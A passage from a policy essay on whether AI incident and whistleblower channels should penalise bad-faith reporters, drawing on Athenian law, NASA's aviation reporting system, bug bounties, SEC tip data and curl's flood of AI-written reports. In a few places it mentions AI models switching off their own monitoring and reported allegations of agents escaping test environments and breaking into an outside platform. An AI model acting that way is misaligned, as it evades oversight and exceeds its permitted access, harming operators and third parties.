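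When courts do award fees, the sums can be ruinous. A judge in Mississippi ordered one whistleblower to pay nearly $1.1 million, according to Feldesman's *Qui Tam Defendants Earn Notable Win in Whistleblower's "Frivolous" Lawsuit*. Dinsmore's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Multi-Million Dollar Attorney Fee Award Against Qui Tam Relator* reports a larger award that survived an appeal. Feldesman calls the provision "rarely-used" and Dinsmore calls it "underutilized". Neither law firm gives a count, and firms that represent defendants may well want it used more. But the courts' language also suggests that awards are uncommon.

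Companies can also bring these suits and owe the fees. LexBlog describes a suit by the drug maker Amphastar against another drug maker, Aventis. Duane Morris reports that a New York court ordered a company called Fox Rx to pay the costs of a business it had accused. The False Claims Act can therefore penalise a rival, which Article 23(2) normally can't. But an AI case would have to involve federal money, as it might if a developer lied to the Pentagon about a model's test results. An incident report to the state of California can't trigger the rule because it isn't a lawsuit.

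### Lying to officials

In the United States, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years, whether or not they were under oath. Federal perjury carries the same maximum sentence but requires an oath or a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. For either crime, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person did not believe what they said.

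One objection to punishing only lies was that people can more easily avoid lying if they never check the facts. American criminal law partly answers this, because courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. That rule might cover a start-up that suspected its story was false and told its staff not to look at the evidence, but it would not cover an engineer who didn't bother to look.

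Which rule applies to a lie about AI depends on who tells it and to whom:

| The lie | Rule that could apply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An employee in the EU invents a breach of the AI Act and reports it to the AI Office | Article 23(2) | Varies by country, plus compensation |
| An employee lies to a US federal agency about a dangerous model | False-statement law | Up to five years in prison |
| An informant lies in a sworn report of chip smuggling, if that bill passes | Perjury | Up to five years in prison |
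| An employee makes a bad-faith complaint of retaliation, if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act passes | Aviation fee rule | Up to $1,000 |
| A whistleblower invents a fraud on the federal government, sues alone and loses | False Claims Act | The defendant's legal fees |
| A competitor sends California an invented incident report | None of the above | Whatever state criminal law provides |

The competitor in the last row is the strategic reporter an authority would most like to deter, but the two federal crimes don't normally cover a lie told only to a state office. California could require a sworn statement, which would burden honest people little, but it could then no longer accept anonymous reports.

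### A remedy that hardly anyone used

The main objection to penalising only proven dishonesty is that few liars will ever be penalised, because it is so hard to prove what somebody knew. Harris argues this by comparing Athens with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where private individuals and companies also brought most criminal prosecutions.

English law let the accused sue for malicious prosecution instead of fining accusers who lost badly. The accused had to prove that there had been no reasonable cause for the accusation. They could also try to have the accuser convicted of perjury or conspiracy, though not after a capital case, for fear of discouraging prosecutors. (Athens made a similar concession for impeachments.) The historian Douglas Hay, on whom Harris relies, describes perjury prosecutions as expensive and difficult.

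Hay searched the records of the three common-law courts at Westminster for malicious-prosecution suits and found none among more than 3,000 civil cases from four sample years between 1740 and 1815. The fuller records of one of those courts, Common Pleas, contained one such suit among 710 actions from six sample years between the mid-seventeenth century and 1840. Hay concludes that few victims of malicious prosecution sued.

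These figures show that the suit was rare, but not what share of malicious accusers escaped. The 710 actions were civil cases of every kind, including disputes unrelated to a prosecution. To judge the remedy, we would need the number of malicious prosecutions, which the court rolls don't record.

### Does rare punishment mean rare lying?

Defenders of penalties for dishonesty can reply that few people are penalised because few people lie. An employee who reports an employer usually has much to lose, and the AI laws in force offer no reward for reporting. If almost everyone who reports is honest, a good rule should penalise almost no one.

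The number of penalties alone can't show how many reports were lies. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 reports and penalises five people for lying. There may have been 100 lies, of which it proved one in twenty, or 1,000, of which it proved one in 200.

The six Sarbanes-Oxley cases give the reply some support. Employers presumably asked for the fee when a complaint looked especially bad, and even then no judge found that the employee had acted dishonestly. A penalty for every failed complaint would also have applied to the many people whose complaints the Department of Labor dismissed only because they worked for a subsidiary.

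But an employer with good evidence of a lie had little reason to ask for a $1,000 award, since a lawyer could easily charge more than that to argue for it. The judges were also looking for bad faith in files about other questions, such as whether the company was listed, and were lenient towards people without lawyers. Since only workers can bring these complaints, the cases provide no evidence about competitors. The fees that Fox Rx had to pay suggest that companies do sometimes bring hopeless cases against other businesses, though such cases aren't necessarily dishonest.

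Athens is the more awkward example for the defenders. Alongside the one-fifth rule, it had a public suit for sycophancy, but Christ identifies nobody who faced one. The surviving evidence is patchy, and Athenians often complained about sycophants, so difficulty of proof seems a better explanation for the lack of known cases than a shortage of suspects.

In England the victim of a false accusation had to pay for a lawsuit, and under Sarbanes-Oxley the employer has to request a fee, which may be less than the request costs to make. An AI authority could avoid this problem by investigating suspected lies itself. It would already have the report and the evidence that disproved it, and a company that had invented an incident might have left emails showing that it did.

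How often the authority proved lies would matter more than the size of the fine. If the authority in the earlier illustration proved only 0.5% of lies instead of 5%, and wrongly penalised honest people as often as before, only a fine above $20 million would deter the rival, and any fine that large would also silence the insider.

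## The case for sorting reports without penalising reporters

An authority could also focus on recognising bad reports quickly rather than punishing them. On this view, the receiving office should deal with the noise. A complaint about a rude chatbot takes a trained official perhaps a minute, and saving that minute doesn't justify a penalty that might frighten off an engineer who has found odd logs.

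Lying to officials would remain illegal, but the authority would not add its own penalty or rely on fear of prosecution to keep its queue short.

### Protection whatever the motive

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) is a guide for legislators published in July 2026 by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. It recommends that the law protect anyone who reasonably believes what they report, meaning that a reasonable person with similar expertise in the same position would believe it too.

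The reporter's motive would not matter, just as it does not under the European directive. Ganz and Koch point out that employers often defeat valid claims by arguing that the whistleblower had mixed motives.

The guide proposes penalties only for companies and managers who retaliate, as Gitau and colleagues do for the federal bill. It also proposes that only employees be able to recover legal fees. If an employee's retaliation claim failed, the employer would bear its own costs, and the guide makes no exception for frivolous claims. That would rule out the $1,000 fee in the aviation law's procedure, which the federal bill borrows.

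The agency would then do most of the work of dealing with bad reports. Ganz and Koch say that any agency receiving AI disclosures needs enough technical expertise to assess them, or ready access to it. They also want deadlines for replies, and cite the European directive, which allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. They think the belief that nobody will act deters whistleblowers most. If so, a slow agency will lose honest reports even if it never fines anyone.

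The guide recommends a "good faith requirement" for companies' internal channels, although it says elsewhere that motive is irrelevant. These are consistent only if good faith means reasonable belief. A company could easily read the phrase as permission to ask whether a reporter holds a grudge.

### How American aviation collects reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

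The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that NASA should receive the reports, because NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules and the FAA expected people to report more if the regulator couldn't identify them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies a thousand feet too low. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to the pilot's report:

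1. The pilot sends NASA a form. A strip at the top carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the power to fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in full. They may telephone the pilot with questions.
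5. NASA removes everything that could identify the pilot, returns the strip as a receipt, and destroys the original report.
6. The reports that analysts have studied in full go into a public database.

The alerts can lead to small fixes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of pavement for a taxiway in bad weather.

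The returned strip also protects the pilot. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator won't ask NASA for the report or use it to punish anyone. But it may hear about the mistake from an air traffic controller and open a case. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
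- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get none of this protection. NASA leaves the names on and sends crime reports to the Department of Justice, accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, and both to the FAA.

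The system began with about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, and by April 2026 NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. Over fifty years it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Researchers also use reports that didn't lead to alerts to study problems such as fatigue and confusing procedures.

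The FAA further extended this approach in October 2026 with an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### Why a report to NASA is not an accusation

Many pilots who write to NASA are reporting their own mistakes, and the immunity gives them a reason to do so. But according to AOPA, an American pilots' association, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so immunity isn't the only reason pilots report.

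If a pilot reports a confusing instruction mainly to get immunity, the report is strategic, but NASA still learns about the problem, and that may save the next crew. This supports the view that an office should give more weight to what a report contains than to why someone sent it.

But a malicious filer can do very little harm through the ASRS. If an airline invented a story about a competitor, NASA would delete the names and open no disciplinary inquiry. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also states that the agency does not verify the reports it receives, so it has no finding of falsehood on which to base a penalty.

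An AI whistleblower usually wants an authority to do something about a particular company. The authority has to know which company it is and then find out whether the allegation is true, and the company may suffer during the investigation. Deleting names wouldn't protect the company much anyway, because so few companies build frontier models that a description of the incident might identify the developer.

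The exclusion of accidents also matters here because most kinds of critical safety incident under California's law involve actual harm. The equivalent events in aviation would mostly be accidents, and NASA would forward those reports with the names on them.

The ASRS is good evidence that people will report near misses in large numbers if they can do so safely, but much weaker evidence that an authority can handle accusations of serious harm without penalising reporters. AI companies could copy it most directly for staff who report their own mistakes. An engineer who had accidentally disabled a model's monitoring could tell a neutral body, and other laboratories could learn from the error without knowing whose it was.

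### How an office can sort reports

Some sorting begins with the reporting form. California asks filers to explain on its form why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which will be hard for someone reporting that a chatbot got a train time wrong. An AI office could also ask whether the filer saw the incident, heard about it from a colleague, or inferred it from something else. An honest person can answer that in a sentence, and the answer helps an official decide which reports to read first.

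An office can also ask for evidence. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks newcomers to check which flaws are eligible and to prepare a working proof of concept, a demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw. The bug bounty programme for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum also requires a proof of concept, and its staff discard reports without one and don't reply.

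A similar rule would suit some AI reports. If a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon, the filer can usually supply the prompt and the answer, and an official can rerun the prompt. But an engineer who saw a model switch off its own monitoring may have no copy of the logs and no right to take one. Officials should therefore move a serious allegation that lacks evidence down the queue, and perhaps follow up by telephone, but not exclude it.

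Duplicate reports are easier to deal with because officials can combine them. If 5,000 people report the same alarming answer from the same chatbot, the office needs only one file that records the number of complaints. Combining reports also limits the damage from a rival who pays fifty people to describe the same invented incident, because officials investigate it only once. But they should be careful about treating the number of complaints as evidence, since fifty people repeating one story may have only one source.

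Finally, the office has to decide what is urgent. NASA separates time-critical bulletins from less urgent notices. Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025, grouped them into five areas of risk and assessed them by severity.

Sorting reports by severity can produce a different order from sorting them by credibility. Suppose one report has a 90% chance of being right about a danger to 10 people, and another has a 2% chance of being right about a danger to 1,000. Multiplying the chance by the number of people gives 9 for the first report and 20 for the second, so the less credible report should come first. A penalty for failed reports would deter people from making reports like the second.

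This method is easy to abuse if filers choose the numbers. A start-up that wants its competitor investigated will claim that thousands of lives are at stake. Officials therefore have to estimate severity and credibility themselves, which requires the technical expertise the guide calls for.

### Restricting the channel

Some organisations go further than sorting and limit who may file, but still fine no one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a narrower rule than the ban on frivolous reports that Grunewald describes. *Eligibility and forms*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, says the SEC can permanently bar people from claiming rewards if they make three or more frivolous applications for one or knowingly lie to the SEC, though they can still send it information.

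The SEC must warn people about each of their first three frivolous applications. If they withdraw the application within 30 days of the warning, it doesn't count against them. An Athenian prosecutor had a similar chance to avoid a penalty if, as Harris thinks, the law let him withdraw his charge at the preliminary hearing.

In September 2021 the SEC (2021) barred two people who had each filed hundreds of applications unrelated to the cases. It said they had taken up considerable staff time and ignored repeated warnings. They were clearly not honest informants who had been unlucky. The chip-smuggling bill is harsher, since its ban would apply to the reports themselves.

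Bug-bounty platforms restrict people sooner but less severely. HackerOne, one of the largest, gives each security researcher a score called "signal", based on the quality of their reports over the past 365 days. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, each company can set a minimum score between −1.0 and 7.0. The usual minimum is zero, which excludes only people whose recent record is negative on balance.

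Someone below a company's minimum can usually still send three trial reports in total to the companies whose minimums they miss. After the third, they must wait up to 90 days. One valid report to any company ends the wait at once and restores all three trial reports, according to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*. During the wait, they can still report to companies that set no minimum or whose minimum they meet.

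These restrictions resemble the Athenian loss of the right to prosecute, but they are much milder:

| Restriction | Trigger | What the person loses | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian ban | One trial with less than a fifth of the votes | The right to bring some or all public suits, as well as 1,000 drachmas | Permanent, in Harris's view |
| SEC bar | Three frivolous applications, or a deliberate lie | All pending and future rewards | Permanent |
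| HackerOne pause | Three trial reports with no valid report | Access to companies whose minimum score the person misses | Up to 90 days |

Banning someone from prosecuting also carried less risk in Athens. A banned man who discovered that an official was stealing could tell a friend, and any willing citizen could prosecute. At an AI company, only one engineer may have seen a particular log. If an authority has stopped accepting that engineer's reports because the last three were wrong, it may never learn about a real problem recorded in that log.

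Another drawback of accuracy scores is that newcomers don't have one. Node.js, a widely used open-source software project, began requiring a signal of at least 1.0 in January 2026, after receiving more than 30 reports in a month that the OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026) describes as invalid. Newcomers could still use the reporting form at first, but by 19 February they could not. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) told them to contact the security team through a chat service instead.

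Most AI whistleblowers will be newcomers in this sense, because few people discover more than one catastrophe in a career. An official would learn almost nothing about them from a score. Scores would be more useful for sorting reports filed by members of the public, since the same person may file every week.

A score also requires the office to know who is filing. HackerOne now requires an identity check before people can report to programmes that pay bounties, but not for its vulnerability disclosure programmes. An AI authority could similarly ask for names only where it pays rewards and accept anonymous reports elsewhere, though it couldn't enforce a limit on the anonymous ones.

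### Refundable deposits

Bug-bounty programmes have also started to ask for money in advance. Cohen explains why in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. Checking for a flaw used to take the reporter a lot of work, so few people submitted reports with a 1% chance of being right. AI lets them produce such reports with little effort, leaving the company to check them. Cohen proposes a deposit of about $100, which the company would return to anyone who was at all earnest, even if mistaken.

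Suppose a company pays a $5,000 bounty for a successful report. A report with a 1% chance of success is worth $50 on average, so a sender profits by submitting as many as possible. If the sender loses a $100 deposit whenever such a report fails, the average loss is $99 per report, more than the expected $50 gain. A researcher whose report has a 30% chance of success expects $1,500, and would lose only $70 on average even if the company unfairly kept the deposit after every failure.

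The security platform Cantina already runs a scheme like this for some bounties. It returns the deposit if the finding is valid, an ordinary mistake, or outside the bounty's scope. Researchers lose the deposit if they submit a low-effort or AI-generated report. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* also lists inflated claims of severity and repeated abuse as grounds for losing it.

In other programmes, honest reporters can lose money. Ethereum's reporting form requires a payment that is not refunded, even if the report is valid. Sherlock, another security platform, keeps the deposit if the flaw was already publicly known, although a researcher might have found it independently and reported it in good faith.

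A deposit that a reporter can lose is a small fine that the office collects in advance. Cantina's version works much like a margin rule, because an ordinary failed report costs nothing and a hopeless one costs $100. Nobody has to chase the money afterwards, but whoever judges the reports has a reason to reject them. Cohen admits that a dishonest company could set up a fake bounty and pocket the payments. A public authority could avoid that temptation by giving lost deposits to charity, as one of Cohen's readers suggests.

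For AI reports, deposits would work best under the chip-smuggling bill, because its reward would attract people with only a 1% chance of winning it. They make much less sense for the state channels, which offer no reward. Honest filers would have to make a payment that might reveal their names, and a $100 deposit would hardly deter a rival who expected to gain $100,000 from delaying a competitor.

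### Can a small office afford to sort?

The obvious objection is that new AI offices won't have many staff to sort reports, so bad reports will bury the good ones if nothing discourages them. Thirty reports in a month were too many for the Node.js security team. An office that accepts reports from anyone in California could receive far more, and AI makes them easy to write. According to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

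Defenders of sorting can point to NASA, where about ten part-time experts reviewed every aviation report within three days, according to the news outlet InvestigateWest. At the time, the number of reports was breaking records and the budget had not grown since 1997. But an AI authority would have to go beyond a first reading to establish whether a report was true, which NASA's experts didn't have to do.

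Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month and spends ten minutes on a first look at each. That takes about 167 hours, roughly the work of one full-time official. If 30 of the reports then need 40 hours each of expert investigation, the office needs another 1,200 hours, the work of seven or eight more people. Most of the staff time goes to the reports that look serious enough to investigate.

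Sorting will remove most careless complaints at the first look, but it offers no good way to catch reports invented by a competent rival, whose engineers know what a convincing report should contain. If five of the 30 serious reports were invented this way, they would waste 200 hours a month.

Penalties also take staff time. To fine someone for a failed report, the office would have to investigate the report, hear the reporter's side and perhaps defend an appeal. Proving that the rival had lied could easily take longer than the original 40 hours. A penalty saves time only if it deters enough bad reports to make up for this, and an office without enough staff to investigate reports properly couldn't punish many liars either.

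The three states' definitions and forms are nearly identical, so one team of specialists could do the first review for all of them. Ganz and Koch ask only that an agency have ready access to expertise, which the states could have without each hiring its own specialists.

Software can do much of the initial review. By HackerOne's own account, AI agents now process close to half of its reports, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates at least as accurately as its human analysts do. In October 2026 the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours, despite near-record numbers. Its analysts can usually test a software flaw themselves, but an office handling AI incident reports often couldn't do the same, because the evidence may exist only on the developer's computers.

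An automatic system will also close some true warnings by mistake. At HackerOne, a person looks again if the researcher comments on the closed report. But someone who reported an AI danger anonymously might never learn that the system had closed their report. An office that relied on such a system would have to give every filer a reference number and a way to check on the report and contest its closure anonymously.

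## How much of the noise in AI reporting is strategic

A penalty for bad faith can prevent only useless reports made in bad faith. It might save an AI authority a great deal of work if most useless reports come from rivals trying to delay a competitor, but it will save almost none if most come from well-meaning people who have misunderstood the form.

Useless reports have four main sources. Some people report out of malice or rivalry, and some because they hope for a reward. Others are careless and may submit AI-written reports without checking them. Companies may also report trivial events because they fear a fine for staying silent.

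### What the AI channels show so far

Nobody appears to have documented a malicious AI incident report or whistleblower disclosure. This is only weak evidence that there have been none, because the channels are new and confidential. A company that learned of a false report against it might also prefer not to publicise the accusation.

California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it may contain little information about the complaints that officials set aside. The EU AI Office doesn't seem to have published figures for its whistleblower tool.

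Two public collections of AI incidents can't fill the gap. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but its editors rely mainly on published news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles automatically. Journalists have already filtered most of what reaches either collection, so the totals reflect press coverage more than the quality of what people tell the authorities.

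The little we know about California suggests that its problem so far has been unreported incidents. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which the company lost control of its models (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). In one, OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

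These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incidents under SB 53. The state said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Bonta's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law instead.

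*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and recommends that the state expand incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, also urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to sort that information as one of the state's main decisions.

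### Two people and 12,000 tips

For numbers, we have to look at older channels. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, a law firm's commentary, gives approximate figures for 2023 as well:

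| Fiscal year | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else | Share from the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 39% |
| 2024 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 56% |
| 2025 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 44% |

In 2024 the pair averaged about 19 tips a day each, including weekends. The total number of tips rose by more than a third that year, but the number from everyone else did not change, so the total alone gave a misleading picture of whistleblowing.

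We don't know why they do it. The SEC pays up to 30% of what it collects, so they may be hoping that one tip in thousands will earn an award, or they may believe everything they report. The SEC barred five people from its award programme in 2025, but it can do this for frivolous award claims, which are different from useless tips.

A fine of $100 per failed tip could cost each of these two around $600,000 a year. But officials who receive thousands of tips from the same person soon learn to recognise them. If dismissing each tip took one minute, all 12,000 would take 200 hours, no more than the five invented reports took in the earlier example of a small office.

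Counting reports is therefore a poor way to measure noise. Those five made up 0.5% of the office's monthly reports but took about 15% of its working hours, so strategic reports could be very rare and still take up a lot of staff time.

The pair also look less important when compared with everything the SEC receives. It received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to Orrick (2026). Even if that count includes every whistleblower tip, the two people sent only about 22% of it.

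### Do rewards produce false claims?

Economists who have studied American reward programmes think few informants lie. FREE Policy Briefs' *Rewarding Whistleblowers to Fight Corruption?* (2017) mentions only "very few anecdotal cases" of malicious or false reporting. It cites a review by Theo Nyrerod and Giancarlo Spagnolo for the evidence. Spagnolo also helped write the model of rewards and fines discussed earlier, so these opinions are not independent.

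A shortage of anecdotes about false reports doesn't tell us how common they are, but the people who warn about them don't have a rate either. Spagnolo and Nyrerod, in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, complain that even important institutions have made claims about rewards with no empirical backing. Some of the warnings may be self-interested. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study that found opposition to whistleblower rewards came mostly from companies with dubious corporate governance.

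The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom examined more than 4,000 suits under the False Claims Act and found little sign that professional repeat filers dominated them.

His result is reassuring about lawsuits, but it may not carry over to a web form. Someone who sues usually needs a lawyer, and a lawyer who earns a fee only if the case succeeds has good reason to turn away a hopeless client. Sending a tip to the SEC costs almost nothing, and there two people did come to dominate. An incident report to California is just as cheap. (Repeat filing isn't proof of dishonesty in any case. A specialist who finds one real fraud after another is also a repeat filer.)

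Rewards can lead people to make bad reports without lying. Buccirossi and colleagues quote another legal scholar, Amanda Rose, who doubts that many people will invent a story under penalty of perjury. She worries instead that a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. An employee at a chip distributor who might earn $10 million by exposing a smuggler may sincerely come to suspect an ordinary shipment to Malaysia.

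A fine for failure might deter that employee, but a penalty for dishonesty can't, because the employee isn't lying. None of the AI incident laws pays for information, though, so this kind of noise should be scarce in their channels for now. The chip-smuggling bill would change that for export violations.

### The flood at curl

The best-documented surge of bad reports comes from software security. curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. The project used to pay bounties for finding security flaws in it. In 2025 it began to receive many AI-written reports that looked professional but were wrong.

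In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, examines one such report. He found that the function it identified as faulty did not exist, the crash it described did not happen, and its record of a debugging session was fictitious.

Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty, according to the technology news site LWN. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which had some effect, though not enough. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026.

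Many of those reports were probably strategic, since Stenberg thinks people labelled every report "critical" because they hoped for a large payment. But there is no sign that anybody wanted to harm curl, and carelessness caused much of the damage. A sender who pasted in a model's answer without reading it might not have known that the debugging session was made up. Stenberg could easily show that the report was false, but to penalise the sender for dishonesty he would have had to show that the sender knew it was false.

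The project began accepting reports through HackerOne again in March, and they arrived at about double the rate of 2025, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. But the nonsense reports had stopped, even though nearly all the senders were still using AI. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the flood. Many other reports identified ordinary bugs.

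Better AI tools probably explain most of the improvement in curl's reports. Ending the bounty took away the reason to gamble on a bad report, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same change. Closing curl's bounty can't have improved the reports that the Linux developers received.

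The maintainers were no less tired. They refused all vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). By late October, about ten new reports were arriving every day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] October 24, 2026*. Each could take hours or days to assess.

More than 90% of the reports the curl team received in recent years described problems that it could quickly rate below "high" severity. From 26 October, the team therefore asked people to post such problems in public, where others could help, and kept the private channel for serious ones. Stenberg (2026) calls this a survival strategy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

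*ignore the slop* (2026) says that its author is sometimes advised to ignore anything written by AI, but can't because the reports are typically correct and ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed.

A single email can now contain a month's work for a software project. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an automated message that told the curl project about 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November, 44 of them of low severity. The message came from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had asked to join.

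Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than running it. Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, the engineers' review time came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

A penalty for bad faith would not have helped curl after March, because bad faith was no longer the problem. A fine for every failed report would have done harm, because about five in six reports did not turn out to be vulnerabilities, and the project would have fined most of the people who sent it accurate descriptions of bugs.

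An AI authority could go through the same two stages. At first it might receive invented incidents written by people's chatbots. Later, as the tools improved, it might receive thousands of accurate reports of minor faults, which aren't strictly noise. The authority would still be overwhelmed, but the remedy would be more staff or a narrower reporting form.

### When fines for silence create noise

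The fourth source of noise is the fear of punishment for not reporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) shows how this fear can create noise when governments require banks to report suspicious transactions.

In his model a bank sees signs that a transaction may be money laundering but can't be certain. It then decides whether to tell the government, which has limited staff and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. If the bank stays silent and the transaction turns out to be laundering, the bank may have to pay a fine. If it files an unnecessary report, it loses only the effort of filing.

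As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions it considers less and less suspicious. In the extreme case, it reports everything, and the government learns nothing from the reports because they no longer show which transactions the bank finds most suspicious. Takáts found the American evidence consistent with this.

A simplified version shows what could happen with AI incidents. Let p be the chance that an event is one the developer must report, d the chance that the authority would find out if the developer stayed silent, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The developer saves money by reporting when

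p × d × F > c, which is the same as p > c/(dF)

Suppose that filing costs $20,000 in staff time and legal advice, and that the authority discovers half of all concealed incidents. A developer has 10 events with a 60% chance of being reportable, 40 with a 10% chance, and 200 with a 2% chance. The authority has enough staff to investigate 50 reports and can't tell from reading them which are the most serious:

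| Fine for silence | Developer reports events with a chance above | Reports | Real incidents among them | Real incidents the authority finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 40% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| $1 million | 4% | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| $3 million | 1.3% | 250 | 14 | About 3 |

Raising the fine from $100,000 to $1 million helps because the authority hears about more real incidents and can still investigate every report. Raising it again to $3 million brings in four more real incidents but buries them among 236 reports of little importance, and the authority finds fewer real incidents than it did with the $100,000 fine. All incident numbers are averages.

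The damage depends on the authority being unable to tell the reports apart. If it could pick out the 50 reports most likely to be real, it would still find 10 real incidents even under the highest fine. Good sorting therefore remedies crying wolf as well as careless complaints.

Takáts proposes two others: lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $40,000 fee would triple the cost of filing and bring the developer's threshold back to 4%, even with a $3 million fine. An Athenian-style fine for failed reports would also make developers more selective. But the law already punishes them for reporting too little, so if it also punished them for reporting too much, they would have to guess which mistake would cost them less.

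So far, American developers have little reason to file needless reports. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and a $1 million fine is small for a company that trains frontier models. The formula can also predict under-reporting. A developer might expect a report to cost it $2 million by starting an inquiry and delaying a product. It would then save money by staying silent, even if it were certain that it had to report the incident and that the authority would discover it.

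The danger is greater in Europe, where the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, enough to make its lawyers report almost anything. California could create a similar problem if it both widened the definition to include near misses and raised the fines.

### What an Athenian-style fine would reach

A fine for reports that fail badly and a penalty for proven dishonesty would affect different kinds of noise:

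| Source of noise | Fine for reports that fail badly | Penalty for proven dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Malice or rivalry | Deters it if the authority knows who filed and the fine outweighs the gain | Deters it if the authority can often prove the lie |
| Hope of reward | Deters people who file many hopeless reports | Deters invention, but not wishful suspicion |
| Carelessness | Deters people who know about the fine and could have checked | Has almost no effect |
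| Developers' fear of fines for silence | Works only by punishing reports that the law encourages | Has no effect, because the reports are sincere |

The Athenian fine would probably work best against people who file reports in bulk or carelessly, although Athens aimed it at malicious prosecutors. Athens had less need to worry about carelessness because a prosecutor had to summon the defendant, attend a hearing and argue his case before 501 jurors, and few people would have done all that without a strong reason. An AI incident report takes a few minutes, or a few seconds if software writes it.

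A fine is therefore poorly suited to the noise that an AI authority is most likely to receive. Careless members of the public often won't know that a fine exists until they receive one. A filing limit or a small deposit would deter people who send hopeless reports in bulk just as well, and more easily. The strongest reason for a fine is still to deter rivals with convincing false stories, but there is no evidence of them in AI reporting.

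For every report it closes, an authority could start recording how many hours the report took, why it failed and whether anything pointed to an invented story. Legislators would learn more about the need for a penalty from a year of such records in California than from the SEC's tip counts or curl's troubles.

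## Whether penalties silence honest reporters

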